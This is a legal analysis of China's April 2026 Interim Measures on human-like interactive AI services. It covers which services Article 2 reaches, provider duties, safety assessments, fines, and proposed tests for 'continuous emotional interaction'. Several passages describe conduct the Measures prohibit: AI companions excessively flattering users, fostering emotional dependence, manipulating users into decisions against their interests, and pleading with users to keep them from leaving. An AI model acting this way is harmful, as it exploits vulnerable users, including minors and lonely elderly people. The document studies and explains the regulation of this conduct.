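# Which services China's April 2026 rules on human-like interactive AI cover, and how large their market is

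## What are the Measures, and what follows if a service is covered?

The Interim Measures for the Administration of Human-like (Anthropomorphic) Interactive AI Services (the Measures) are Chinese rules for AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking, and that keep up an emotional exchange with the user. Apps that offer an AI friend or romantic partner are the clearest example. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures on 10 April 2026 with four other central bodies: the National Development and Reform Commission (which handles economic planning), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police) and the State Administration for Market Regulation. The Measures took effect on 15 July 2026.

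Article 2 of the Measures defines which services are covered, and the key element of the definition is "continuous emotional interaction". Providers of covered services have duties that makers of ordinary chatbots do not. Published summaries disagree about some of these duties. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所), contains all 32 articles, and the full text settles most of the disagreements.

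### Origin and legal rank

The CAC published a first version of the rules (the draft) under its own name on 27 December 2025, in 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), and took public comments until 25 January 2026. The five bodies issued the final text eleven weeks after comments closed, which gave providers a little over three months to prepare.

The Measures are a departmental rule, which ministries and agencies issue within their own powers. Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, classes them this way in 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), an interview feature in the newspaper Legal Daily. Departmental rules rank below laws passed by China's legislature and regulations issued by the State Council, the central government. Article 1 bases the Measures on several of these higher texts, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Personal Information Protection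 Law and the regulations on protecting minors online. The small penalties are the clearest sign of the Measures' low rank.

Three earlier sets of rules already governed much of the same technology. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022, rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-made or AI-altered text, images and sound) on 10 January 2023, and rules on generative AI on 15 August 2023. All three still apply, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A companion app (an app whose main purpose is conversation or role-play with AI characters) must therefore still file its algorithm, label its output and take responsibility for its training data. A chatbot outside the Measures is still regulated, because the generative AI rules cover nearly any such service open to the Chinese public.

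On the day the Measures were issued, a CAC official explained why further rules were being added. The official described fast growth in cultural communication, childcare and companionship for the elderly, as well as concerns about harm to minors, online information security, people's health and safety, and ethics (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Article 6 still encourages providers to expand into care for children, company for old people and support for groups with special needs.

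State news agency Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) adds survey figures to the case about minors. It cites a 2025 survey by the China Youth and Children Research Center of more than 8,500 minors. Over 60 percent had used AI, and more than 20 percent said they preferred to talk to AI alone and did not want human conversation. Both figures concern AI in general, so they do not show how many children use companion apps.

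On 19 June 2025, well before the draft appeared, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an app for chatting with AI characters. MLex's *China AI chatbot operator summoned by Shanghai regulator over content moderation failures* (2025), which calls the app Dreamland AI, reports that officials told the operator to fix its content moderation at once. The app had generated vulgar and suggestive content that harmed minors, according to the news site Sixth Tone. Such a summons is a formal interview at which officials tell a company what to correct. Article 29 of the Measures now expressly provides for one when a covered service poses a fairly large safety risk or has had a safety incident.

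Problems persisted in the sector after the summons. In the spring of 2026, reporters from the newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily tested Zhumengdao and several similar apps. *南都AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026) reports that across the apps they found minors' modes that users could skip with one tap, unclear AI labels, sexualised preset characters and, in some apps, a charge to unlock intimate storylines. Two days before the Measures took effect, Zhumengdao announced better age recognition, set hours for minors and a sweep of its existing characters. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026) reports that a rival app had added real-name checks by 15 July but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. The CAC then included AI characters with suggestive output among the targets of a four-month campaign to protect minors online.

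### What a provider must do

The duties fall on the "provider", a term the final text does not define. Most cover how the service behaves over weeks of use, and only a few cover what it may output in a single reply.

Article 8 prohibits providers from excessively flattering users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction that damages their real relationships. It also prohibits emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Under Article 10, providers may not design a service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction. The article also requires providers to be able to warn about over-dependence and guide users on emotional boundaries.

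It is much less clear how an inspector would establish a breach. Neither article includes a way to measure excessive flattery. In the Legal Daily (法治日报) commentary *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* (2026), Ma Yufei argues that the effect of an emotional reply depends on its strength, frequency and timing, so checking single messages for unlawful content would miss it. Ma wants technical standards to turn the duties into testable parameters. Ma also asks who such standards should bind when different companies build the model, fine-tune it, run the app and sell the device.

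The rules for a crisis are more concrete. Article 12 obliges the provider to have users register and supply their age and a guardian or emergency contact. Article 13 then sets out a graded response:

- If the provider finds a user in extreme distress, the service must promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help.
- If the user is suffering or has suffered a major financial loss, or clearly shows signs of self-harm, suicide or another threat to life or health, the provider must intervene with assistance and promptly reach the guardian or emergency contact.

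This has already changed how people sign up. 钟 (2026), in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*, a report for the overseas edition of People's Daily, found that the companion apps EVE and MoMood now ask adults for their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. Ordinary users give up a good deal of privacy in case of a rare emergency, although Article 13 allows the monitoring only if users' privacy is protected.

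Article 14 bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18 and requires a guardian's consent before a child under 14 may use any other covered service. Providers must build a minors' mode with reminders of reality and time limits. Guardians must be able to receive risk alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and cap spending. Providers must also take effective steps to recognise minors. When they find one, they must switch the account to minors' mode or take other measures that state rules prescribe, and anyone misidentified must be able to appeal. Some platforms go beyond these requirements and shut minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., 钟 reports. Article 15 requires less for elderly users, mainly clear risk warnings, guidance on healthy use and prompt answers to requests for help.

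Article 16 gives users the right to copy and delete their chat records, and bars the provider from passing them to third parties unless the law provides otherwise or the user clearly agrees. Before a provider trains a model on interaction data that count as sensitive personal information, which includes health data, it needs the user's separate consent, meaning agreement to that specific use. Zhang says in the 法治日报 interview that a general clause in the terms of service is not enough for model training. This consent rule does not cover personal information that is not legally sensitive, and the Measures give no method for separating sensitive from other personal information within a long emotional chat.

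The summaries disagree about who must receive the two-hour reminder in Article 18. The article requires providers to label AI output and to make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI service and not a person. When a provider notices signs of over-dependence or addiction, it must also show a pop-up or similar notice that the content comes from an AI. Article 18 also requires a reminder about time spent after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins lists this reminder among the steps for users who show signs of dependence, but the full text contains no such condition, and 钟 also describes the reminder as a general one. A provider that followed the narrower reading would leave most of its users without the reminder, even though a timer for every user is much easier to build than a system that detects dependence. Article 18 doesn't specify what counts as continuous use,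 such as whether a ten-minute break restarts the two hours.

Article 19 also requires providers to stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword. The provider may not hold users back by carrying on the conversation, as when a companion character pleads with its user to stay. Cui Jingzi's *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (法治日报, 2026) argues that the right to exit should rule out emotional pressure of any kind. If the provider closes the whole service, Article 20 requires it to notify users in advance, or to make a prompt public announcement if advance notice is impossible.

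In addition to building these visible features, providers must run ethics reviews and algorithm audits, check and clean their training data, keep logs, handle complaints within stated deadlines, and restrict or suspend a service if they discover a major safety risk in it.

### Safety assessments, app stores and fines

The heaviest procedural duty is the safety assessment under Article 22. A provider must assess its service and send the report to the CAC's office in its province in any of these circumstances:

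- it launches a covered service, or adds functions of that kind;
- new technology or a new application changes the service in a major way;
- the service has at least 1 million registered users or at least 100,000 monthly active users, meaning people who open it at least once in a month;
- the service carries risks that may affect national security or the public interest;
- another circumstance arises that the CAC or other departments have specified.

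Internet regulators at provincial level or above can also order an assessment by notice.

Launching a service is enough to require an assessment, whatever its number of users, so even an app with fifty users needs one when it opens to the public. Because the rule also covers added functions, a company that builds a companion feature into an existing product, such as a large general chatbot, has the same duty as a start-up with a new app. Article 22 does not specify whether the 100,000 monthly users of such a product include everyone who uses the app or only those who use the companion feature.

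The Measures contain no transitional clause for services that were already running when they took effect on 15 July 2026. A service above either user threshold on that day met a condition for assessment immediately. A smaller service that has not changed since its launch does not clearly fit any of the listed circumstances, unless it carries a wider security risk or a regulator asks for an assessment.

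Under Article 23, the assessment must cover, among other things, safeguards, the handling of training data, the response to users in crisis, protection of minors and the elderly, complaints, and the repair of known problems. It must also cover the number of users, their ages and the time they spend on the service. Provincial regulators should therefore receive the figures needed to work out the size of the covered market. They share the reports with other departments, but the Measures do not require the reports to be published. Each year the provincial offices review the reports on paper. If a provider has not assessed its service as required, they can order it to redo the assessment by a deadline, and can inspect it on site if they think it necessary.

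Under Article 25, app stores must also verify the safety assessment and filings of any app that offers a covered service. If an app breaks the rules, the store must refuse to list it, attach a warning, suspend it or remove it. Latham & Watkins describes the assessment as due before launch, while Article 22 ties it to launch without using the word "before". The difference hardly matters for an app that depends on a store, because the store has to see the paperwork before listing the app.

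Article 30 sets out the penalties. Authorities must first apply those in existing laws and State Council regulations. If these contain nothing suitable, the authorities issue a warning or public criticism under the Measures and order the provider to correct the fault by a deadline. They can also require the provider to suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses to correct the fault, or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service concerned and may add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly 1,500 to 15,000 US dollars). If the breach has endangered people's life or health and caused actual harm, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan. A provider that corrects an ordinary fault in time faces no fine under this article, so *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* (Duball) makes the lower range sound more automatic than it is by attaching it to "simple violations".

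Even the maximum fine is negligible for a large technology company. A stop order or removal from the app stores would cost far more, and so may ongoing identity checks, crisis monitoring and assessments. An analyst at the consultancy CCID, quoted by 钟, expects higher compliance costs and a possible market shake-out in the short term. Some companies chose to withdraw features instead. According to Xinhua, the companies behind the major AI assistants Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had announced the suspension of their agent functions by the day the Measures took effect.

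## How does Article 2 define a covered service?

A company has the duties of a provider only if its product meets the definition in Article 2 of the Measures. The article consists of a definition, some examples and an exclusion, each in its own paragraph. In substance, City-Yuwa's translation of the final text gives them as follows:

- Definition: the Measures apply to the use of AI technology to provide the public within China with a service of continuous emotional interaction that simulates a natural person's personality traits, thinking patterns and communication style.
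- Examples: such services include emotional care, companionship, support and similar interactive services, in the form of text, images, audio, video or other media.
- Exclusion: the Measures do not apply to customer service, knowledge question answering, work assistants, education, scientific research and similar services where these involve no continuous emotional interaction.

### The parts of the definition

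The definition begins with "AI technology", a term that the Measures do not define. The 2023 generative AI rules are narrower, since they cover only AI that generates text, images, audio, video or other content. A companion that picked its replies from a stock of prewritten lines might therefore fall under the Measures alone, if picking replies counted as AI. This question will arise for few products. Xin Yanyan, of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan University, writes in *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026) that large language models (the systems behind modern chatbots) are the mainstream way to build artificial intimacy.

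The service must also be offered to the public within China. The definition does not mention payment, so it applies equally to free and paid apps.

The service must also simulate a natural person, which is the legal term for a human being as opposed to a company. It does not have to resemble anyone in particular. According to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by the law firm Han Kun, the Measures deal with how an algorithm interacts with people, while the CAC's separate draft rules on digital humans (computer-made figures such as virtual presenters) deal with whose identity it takes on. An invented girlfriend can therefore meet the definition as easily as an imitation of a pop star.

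The Chinese text of Article 2 joins personality traits, thinking patterns and communication style with "and", so read literally, it covers only services that simulate all three. A provider could then argue that its service isn't covered because its character has a distinctive way of talking but no thinking pattern of its own. An inspector would find that argument very hard to test, because a character's personality and thinking show only in what it writes or says.

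Lawyers who have broken the definition into parts treat simulation as a single condition rather than counting its three features separately. Han Kun lists the core elements as simulated personality, emotional interaction and continuity. Zhang Ying (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, an article for the Chinese publication Internet Law Review, gives nearly the same list and treats every element as indispensable. This reading seems more workable, and it fits how developers build these products. According to Xin, they give the chatbot a persona, then use memory of past exchanges and learning from feedback to keep its personality consistent.

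This condition excludes few products. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, an analysis of the draft, places speech-to-text and image generation clearly outside the rules because those tools are not meant for human-like interaction. A chatbot that speaks warmly in the first person is much harder to exclude this way, so for most chatbots coverage depends on the last element, continuous emotional interaction.

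English versions of the definition translate one adjective differently. People's Government of Hunan Province's *China Regulates AI Human-like Interaction Services to Protect Minors* (2026) uses "continuous", while Latham & Watkins uses "ongoing". The Chinese word is *chixuxing* (持续性), meaning lasting or persistent. The wording in 钟's report shows that the rule on reminders after two hours of continuous use has a different word, *lianxu* (连续), meaning without a break. This suggests that an interaction can be persistent under Article 2 even if each conversation is short. Someone who talks to the same character for ten minutes each night would never trigger the two-hour reminder but could still be using a covered service.

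Han Kun supports this reading and regards continuity as the key to the distinction. The firm places a one-off customer service conversation outside the rules and considers long-term emotional companionship a main target. The Measures set no minimum number of days or messages to separate the two.

"Emotional interaction" is no more precise. Dong and Wang (2026), of Xiamen University's intellectual property institute, call the concept highly abstract in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement*. They distinguish it from functional interaction, in which a user talks to a machine to get information, complete a task or learn something. They fear that if the rules blur this difference, low-risk services will face heavy regulation and inspectors will have less time for services that foster dependence.

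The examples in Article 2 show that a service can be covered whatever its medium, whether it is a text-only companion or one with a face and voice. They list emotional care, companionship and support as purposes, but the list is open because the Chinese sentence ends it with the equivalent of "and so on". Zhang Ying nevertheless treats those three as the purpose that a covered service must have.

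Other articles suggest that the Measures cover a wider class of services. Article 14 bans virtual relatives and partners for minors and then regulates "other" covered services, which means that virtual partners are covered too. Article 6 encourages providers to expand into cultural communication and childcare, which would make little sense if the Measures never covered such uses. Under Article 31, a covered service that involves health care or finance must also follow the rules for those sectors, so a professional purpose does not by itself exempt a product from the Measures.

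### The exclusion and its condition

The exclusion covers a customer service bot or study aid only if it involves no continuous emotional interaction. The Chinese sentence lists the kinds of service and then adds this condition, and Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) follows the same order almost word for word. Zhang Ying expressly calls the condition a premise of the exclusion.

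Some explanations leave out the condition. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, says in Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) that AI tools for customer service, question answering, work, education and research fall outside the rules because they do not involve continuous emotional interaction. This fairly describes most such tools but overstates the exemption, since a company could conclude that anything it sells as a study aid is exempt.

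The rules don't cover a bank's customer service bot that helps a customer replace a stolen card and adds a sympathetic sentence. But if the bank gives the bot a name and a memory, and it asks a lonely pensioner about her grandchildren every morning, calling it "customer service" no longer exempts it. Zhang Ying gives a similar hypothetical case, in which regulators punish the maker of an AI "study companion" because its flattery has made children emotionally dependent on it.

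The exclusion does not narrow the definition, because a service without continuous emotional interaction already falls outside it. The list of excluded services, such as work assistants, still helps companies and inspectors see which products the five departments did not have in mind. A product that loses the exclusion is covered only if it also simulates a person and meets the rest of the definition.

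Zhang Ying thinks that when people use a product in a way its provider did not intend, the Measures give more weight to the provider's intention and the product's main function than to what users actually do. But neither "intention" nor "main function" appears in Article 2. Dong and Wang propose limiting the definition to services whose main function or feature is to establish, maintain or strengthen a continuous emotional relationship. Their proposal would be largely unnecessary if Article 2 already contained that limit. A provider that relies on its product's official purpose is therefore relying on an interpretation. The condition in the exclusion also counts against the provider, because that condition depends on what the service involves.

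Press accounts have added to the confusion over customer service. On the day the Measures took effect, the state-run newspaper Economic Information Daily opened its report by listing customer service first among several uses of human-like interactive services. The English version, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), appeared on a Chinese government website two weeks later and kept the example. A commentary in Zhejiang Daily, another official newspaper, *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026), said the Measures encourage innovation in human-like customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research.

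Neither account changes the law. The Zhejiang Daily commentary also merges two provisions, since Article 6 encourages none of the uses it names. Most likely, both newspapers use "human-like" in its everyday sense, which includes a polite bot with a human name. Article 2 covers such a bot only if it also has a continuous emotional interaction with the user.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

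The CAC's December 2025 draft had a single broad definition, which the final text narrows in several places.

| Point | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| What the rules govern | Products or services | Services |
| What the AI simulates | Human traits | A natural person's traits |
| Central element | Emotional interaction | Continuous emotional interaction |
| Text, images, audio and video | Part of the definition | Part of the examples |
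| Examples of emotional interaction | None | Emotional care, companionship and support |
| Excluded services | None | Five named kinds and similar services, if they involve no continuous emotional interaction |
| Smaller class with stricter rules | "Emotional companionship services", with no definition | Virtual intimate relationships, such as virtual relatives and partners |
| Imitating an elderly user's relatives | Banned | Not banned |
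| Provider | Organisations and individuals that use AI to provide a covered service | No definition |

Some of these changes probably matter little. "Natural person" is a more exact legal term than "human", but a character that met one description would normally meet the other. Removing "products" probably doesn't exempt makers of physical devices, because the final text covers any service that meets the definition and its list of media is open-ended.

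The change to the smaller class has larger effects. The draft required a guardian's consent before a minor could use an "emotional companionship service", and only providers of such services had to offer an easy exit. Since the draft did not define the term, providers could not know whether these duties applied to them. The final text drops the term and extends the exit rule to every covered service. The strictest treatment now applies to services that offer minors virtual intimate relationships. The examples of virtual relatives and partners are clearer than anything in the draft.

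The final text is more permissive than the draft for elderly users. For example, the draft prohibited providing a virtual grandson for a widower, but this is now a lawful covered service with the usual safeguards.

### Could the definition reach nearly every chatbot?

The draft's breadth worried several readers. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, Singer and Sheehan (2026) argued that the draft's definition could cover far more than companion apps. They wrote that nearly all public chatbots could be said to simulate human personality, and that most can engage in emotional interaction when a user prompts them. They also cited the draft's undefined term "emotional companionship services", which suggested that companion apps were only part of the regulated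 class.

Other commentators on the draft took the same view or left the question open. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026), a law firm's client note, said the regulated services included AI companions, personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots. Geopolitechs found it unclear whether general text chatbots already engaged in emotional interaction. Han Kun's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (2025), published a few days after the draft, asked whether purely educational or factual exchanges were excluded.

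Singer and Sheehan themselves doubted that the CAC would use the full breadth of the wording. The draft would have required companies to get each user's separate consent before training a model on that user's interaction data. Almost all Chinese AI companies train on such data, so applying this rule to every chatbot would have damaged the country's competitiveness. They also noted that China had spent three years making it simpler to comply with its AI rules. As a possible compromise, they suggested regulating a type of behaviour that different products might display, and leaving the exact boundary to technical standards.

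The final text resolves much of their concern. The interaction must be continuous, so an assistant that comforts a user once, on request, no longer meets the definition on that ground alone. Han Kun's question about factual exchanges is also resolved, because the exclusion lists knowledge question answering. The term "emotional companionship services" has been removed, so the argument based on it no longer applies. Latham & Watkins accordingly describes the Measures as notably narrower in scope than the generative AI rules.

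However, a general assistant (a chatbot offered for many tasks) may remember its user, keep a steady personality and return to the same emotional subject for months. Article 2 does not exempt it for being general, and the exclusion does not apply if the service involves continuous emotional interaction. The final text therefore requires more than the draft did to cover a general chatbot, but it can still cover one.

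One change from the draft weakens the practical argument for a narrow scope. Singer and Sheehan expected a narrow application largely because of the consent rule for training data, which in the final text covers only sensitive personal information. Applying the Measures to a large assistant would therefore burden its developer less than the draft would have. The argument still has some force because the remaining burdens are considerable, especially collecting emergency contacts and monitoring users in distress.

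### Who counts as a provider?

Article 30 of the draft defined providers as organisations and individuals that use AI technology to provide human-like interactive services. The definition was nearly circular, so its deletion from the final text removes little guidance. The final text no longer states expressly that an individual can be a provider, but it does not exclude individuals.

A company that uses a human-like system only internally is probably not a provider, because it does not offer the system to the public. The generative AI rules expressly exclude companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. The Measures have no such sentence, but Latham & Watkins concludes from the word "public" that services for internal use or for research and development would likely fall outside them.

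The Measures do not explain how open a service must be before its users are "the public". This leaves difficult cases, such as an employer that offers a wellbeing companion to 50,000 staff or a care home that offers one to its residents. The exclusion for scientific research might not help a laboratory that recruited volunteers to chat with an AI friend for a month, because the study would involve continuous emotional interaction. The laboratory would have to argue instead that its volunteers were not the public.

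More often, several businesses share the work. One company may train a language model and sell access to it, while another builds the companion app. Dong and Wang criticise the Measures for failing to separate these roles. They call the company that serves users the direct provider, and the supplier of the model, software interface or other key technology the indirect provider. The draft's definition, which was later deleted, did not distinguish between the two either.

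Dong and Wang's best textual evidence is Article 11, which sets rules for providers that carry out pre-training and fine-tuning. They think it may refer to model suppliers, because many app companies never do pre-training, the first and largest stage in building a model. But the article could equally apply to a company that trains its own model and also runs the app. Providers must also make a service agreement with users, contact their guardians in an emergency and stop when they ask to leave. A supplier with no direct contact with users could not easily do any of this, so "provider" seems, on balance, to mean the company that runs the service.

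Other Chinese AI rules address the supply chain more explicitly. The deep synthesis rules of 2023 put filing duties on both technical supporters and service providers, according to Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). The digital-human draft distinguishes technical supporters, service providers, service users and the platforms that spread the content. The CAC therefore already had wording that could cover model suppliers but did not use it in the Measures. This supports the narrower reading of "provider", although the omission could also be an oversight.

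Dong and Wang would make a supplier's responsibility depend on its knowledge and control. Under their proposal:

- A supplier of a general model that does not know about an emotional use would answer mainly for lawful training, basic security and the prevention of technical risks.
- A supplier that knows or should know about the use, and continues without reasonable limits, would owe a duty of care and bear liability for its fault.
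- A supplier that knowingly supports an unlawful or clearly dangerous service could be liable for doing so.

They would also require suppliers to prohibit emotional manipulation in their contracts, watch for high-risk uses of the interface, and warn or cut off dangerous customers. They mainly worry that the present text could burden both kinds of company equally, although the app operator designs the interaction and profits when users stay longer. If "provider" means only the app operator, an operator that buys access to a model could be responsible for a tendency to flatter that comes from the model and that it may have limited means to correct. In a commentary for 法治日报, the legal scholar Chen Zihan argues that duties should fall on the service provider best able to identify and prevent a risk. In the case of flattery, that may be the model's developer, but the Measures contain no rule for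 dividing the duties.

Characters created by users also raise the question of who counts as the provider. Many platforms let users write a character's name, history and manner, and then publish the character for others. Such a user might have counted as a provider under the draft, which referred to individuals. Under the final text, the platform is the more natural candidate, because it runs the model, holds the accounts and can interrupt a dangerous conversation. Sang takes the same view in Science and Technology Daily, saying that the rules require platforms to take responsibility for safety. Another expert in the article, Huang Wenhong of a government-affiliated research institute, expects platforms to review characters more strictly when users create and publish them.

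A hobbyist who buys access to a model and opens a public companion website serves users directly, without a platform in between. Article 2 sets no minimum size and does not require a provider to be a company, so the hobbyist could well be one. The digital-human draft is also clearer here. According to Han Kun, it gives those who use a digital-human service the same duties as the provider to disclose identity, review content and respond to emergencies. The Measures impose no comparable duties on the creators of characters.

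### Do the Measures apply to foreign companies?

Lawyers have reached different conclusions about whether the rules cover services from abroad. Han Kun's commentary on the draft observed that the text did not limit providers to Chinese entities. Providing a service to the public within China could include supplying it from outside the country, so a foreign company could fall under the rules. Latham & Watkins, writing about the final text, considers it unlikely that the Measures extend to offshore providers, because they do not mention foreign providers, whereas the generative AI rules expressly apply to them.

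The two firms read different versions, but that does not explain their disagreement. Both versions contain the same phrase about providing a service to the public within China, and it specifies where the users are but not where the company is. The deleted definition of a provider did not mention location either, so Han Kun's argument also applies to the final text.

Latham's conclusion fits the rest of the Measures better. Providers submit safety assessments to the CAC's office in their own province, and a company with no presence in China has no such province. Chinese authorities would also struggle to enforce the penalties abroad. The rules can still affect foreign developers, however. A mainland app store must check any companion app it lists, and a Chinese subsidiary that runs the service counts as a provider.

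The rules appear not to cover a Chinese company that serves only users abroad. Geopolitechs read the draft as excluding products aimed at overseas users, and the phrase is unchanged in the final text.

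## When does a conversation become continuous emotional interaction?

The Measures cover a virtual boyfriend but not a retailer's chatbot that apologises for a lost parcel. They contain no test or list of features for classifying the many conversations in between.

In its commentary on the draft, Han Kun observed that "emotional interaction" might need further clarification. The final text added the word "continuous", so companies now have two vague terms to interpret. Chinese lawyers and scholars have proposed several ways to interpret them, and two US states have written definitions for similar products.

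### The standard that could supply a test

Chinese regulators often leave details of this kind to technical standards. The generative AI rules of 2023 set general requirements for what models may produce. Some months later TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, set out how companies should test their training data and their models' output. For the later rules on labelling AI content, TC260's standard took effect on the same day as the rules. Singer and Sheehan, who describe both cases, reported in February 2026 that TC260 had called for submissions for a standard to accompany the Measures. They expected the meaning of "emotional interaction" to be a key issue for its drafters.

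TC260's working group on AI discussed the planned standard, Basic Security Requirements for Anthropomorphic Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence, in Zhuhai during a week of meetings that ended on 3 April 2026, seven days before the final Measures came out. *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), by SESEC, a European-funded project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes the proposal as mandatory, with basic and enhanced levels of requirements. The proposal focuses on data security, content safety and risk management. The group's leaders expected approval for publication in April 2027, nine months after the Measures took effect, but the drafters first had to revise the text heavily to match the final Measures.

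Even then, the standard may not settle who is covered. SESEC's list of debated points includes over-reliance on AI, control over the deletion of a system's memory, child protection and a classification that was too coarse, but not the meaning of emotional interaction. A company could learn from such a standard how to run a covered service and might still not know whether its own service is covered.

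No such standard was in force by late November 2026. On the day the Measures took effect, Fan Kefeng, a deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told Economic Information Daily that work on supporting standards would come next. TC260's AI group met again three days later, and according to a post on the portal Sina, AI safety standards in six fields would soon go out for public comment. The post alone does not show that the standard for covered services was among them.

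Ma Yufei, writing in 法治日报 on 26 November, counted only one mandatory national standard that applies to these services, and it deals with labelling AI output. Most of the other standards are voluntary. Chinese courts usually treat a voluntary standard as a guide to how careful a company should have been, not as a duty in itself. A precise definition of continuous emotional interaction in a voluntary standard would therefore help companies but would not settle a dispute with a regulator.

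### Hong Yanqing's three conditions

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260 who regularly takes part in drafting its standards, has made the most technical proposal. According to Singer and Sheehan, Hong would check three conditions:

- the system can recognise emotions, and this capability is currently active;
- the result of the recognition affects what the model produces;
- the model replies in a "structured empathetic style".

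A dialogue that meets two of the three counts as emotional interaction.

A dialogue must meet two of the three conditions, but the conditions overlap. A system can hardly adapt its reply to a user's mood without detecting the mood, so a dialogue in which it does this will normally meet two conditions already. In practice, a dialogue qualifies if the detected mood changes the reply, or if the system detects mood and replies in an empathetic style. An empathetic style without detection is never enough, so a bot that only follows a polite script does not qualify.

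Emotion recognition is hard to define for a large language model. Older systems often had a separate component that labelled messages as angry or sad, and an inspector could check whether it was running. Xin explains that language models instead learn emotional patterns from vast amounts of human text, and that training on human feedback then aligns their emotional expression with what people expect. A model that responds gently to "he left me last night" has in some sense recognised sadness, but it may have no separate component to inspect.

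Counting a language model's built-in ability to detect emotion would be too broad, because nearly every modern chatbot would then engage in emotional interaction whenever its user is upset. Counting only a separate detector would be too narrow, because a romantic character running on a plain language model would meet only the condition about style and fall outside the rules. That would contradict Article 14, which clearly implies that the rules cover virtual partners.

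A separate detector also has good uses. For example, a general assistant could add software that spots suicidal messages and switches the model to calmer replies, but it would then meet two of Hong's conditions. The Measures require providers of covered services to respond to distress in much this way. Yet under Hong's test, a company outside the rules could become subject to them by installing this safeguard, so some companies might decide not to install it.

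A single reply can meet Hong's conditions. This isn't a flaw in the proposal, because Hong was writing about the draft, which did not contain the word "continuous", but the final text requires more. A regulator could use the conditions to decide whether an exchange is emotional, but would need a separate test for whether it is continuous.

### Signs of a lasting relationship

Dong and Wang see no need for a complicated technical analysis. In their view, what matters is whether a stable emotional relationship forms, and the tone of a single exchange says little about that. They suggest four signs:

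- Continuity: the system can carry on an interaction over many turns with the same user, as opposed to giving one-off answers about a task.
- Orientation to the individual: it uses the user's history or preferences to give that person different replies.
- Emotional response beyond the task: the exchange may extend to soothing the user, keeping up the relationship or providing company.
- Non-instrumental purpose: the service mainly exists to build or strengthen something like a human relationship, and not to get a particular job done.

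A service need not show all four signs, and Dong and Wang do not say how many are enough. An AI tutor that remembers a pupil's weak points and teaches her fractions all year shows continuity and orientation to the individual, but the exchange need not be emotional. If any two signs were enough, the rules would cover the tutor, even though Article 2 excludes this kind of education. Emotional response must therefore be present in every case, and the other three signs are evidence of how lasting and personal the exchange is.

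Their proposed redraft of Article 2 sets a stricter test than the signs, because it covers only services whose main function or feature is an emotional relationship. It lists AI pets and virtual companions, virtual idols and digital humans that can form a lasting bond with users, non-medical emotional support, and products that simulate a relative, teacher, classmate or colleague. A last item covers anything else with the same main function.

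The redraft would exempt game characters that keep to the game and avoid subjects such as mental health and self-harm. It would also exempt tools set up for a specific task, such as answering questions about government services or explaining lessons, and systems used only for research or testing and closed to the public. The exclusion for task tools has no condition about continuous emotional interaction, unlike the current exclusion.

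These lists would make many cases easier to decide, but a service can fall on both. An AI "teacher" with a name and a kindly manner belongs on the first list because it simulates a teacher, and on the second because it explains lessons. An official would have to decide which was its main function, and the redraft contains no method for that either.

Han Kun lists three elements (simulated personality, emotional interaction and continuity) and relies on continuity to separate customer service from companionship. That works well for customer service, because a customer with a lost parcel normally stops writing once it is found. It works less well for general assistants, which many people use every day. Someone who asks an assistant for recipes all year and mentions a death in the family once has a continuous interaction, but hardly a continuous emotional one, so the emotional part must itself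 recur or persist.

The firm also warns against assuming that more lifelike products carry more of this risk. It says users can become strongly attached to a text or voice companion that always responds to their feelings, because no body or fixed appearance limits their imagination.

Sang points instead to two product features, long-term memory and role setting. Speaking about the agents that large assistants were about to withdraw in July 2026, Sang said that these features can produce continuous emotional interaction and make users feel that they are talking to a real person. An inspector can check for both features, and a company can switch them off. But Sang also describes agents that use memory to keep track of a long task, and a user can set up a strict copy editor as easily as a devoted girlfriend. The two features make continuous emotional interaction possible but don't show that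 it takes place. Sang therefore wants a clearer line between agents that do tasks and agents that provide company.

Ma would replace the single threshold with a scale. Regulators would grade a service by how strong its persona is, how strongly it caters to users' emotions, how far its design keeps them coming back, and how intense the continuing interaction is. Duties on labelling, time limits, minors and exit would increase with the grade. Dong and Wang note that Article 3 of the Measures already sets out the principle of regulation by category and level, but they find that the later articles do little to apply it. A scale would make mistakes at the boundary less serious, since a borderline service would have light duties instead of either all of them or none. But it would need a new rule, because under Article 2 a service is either covered or not.

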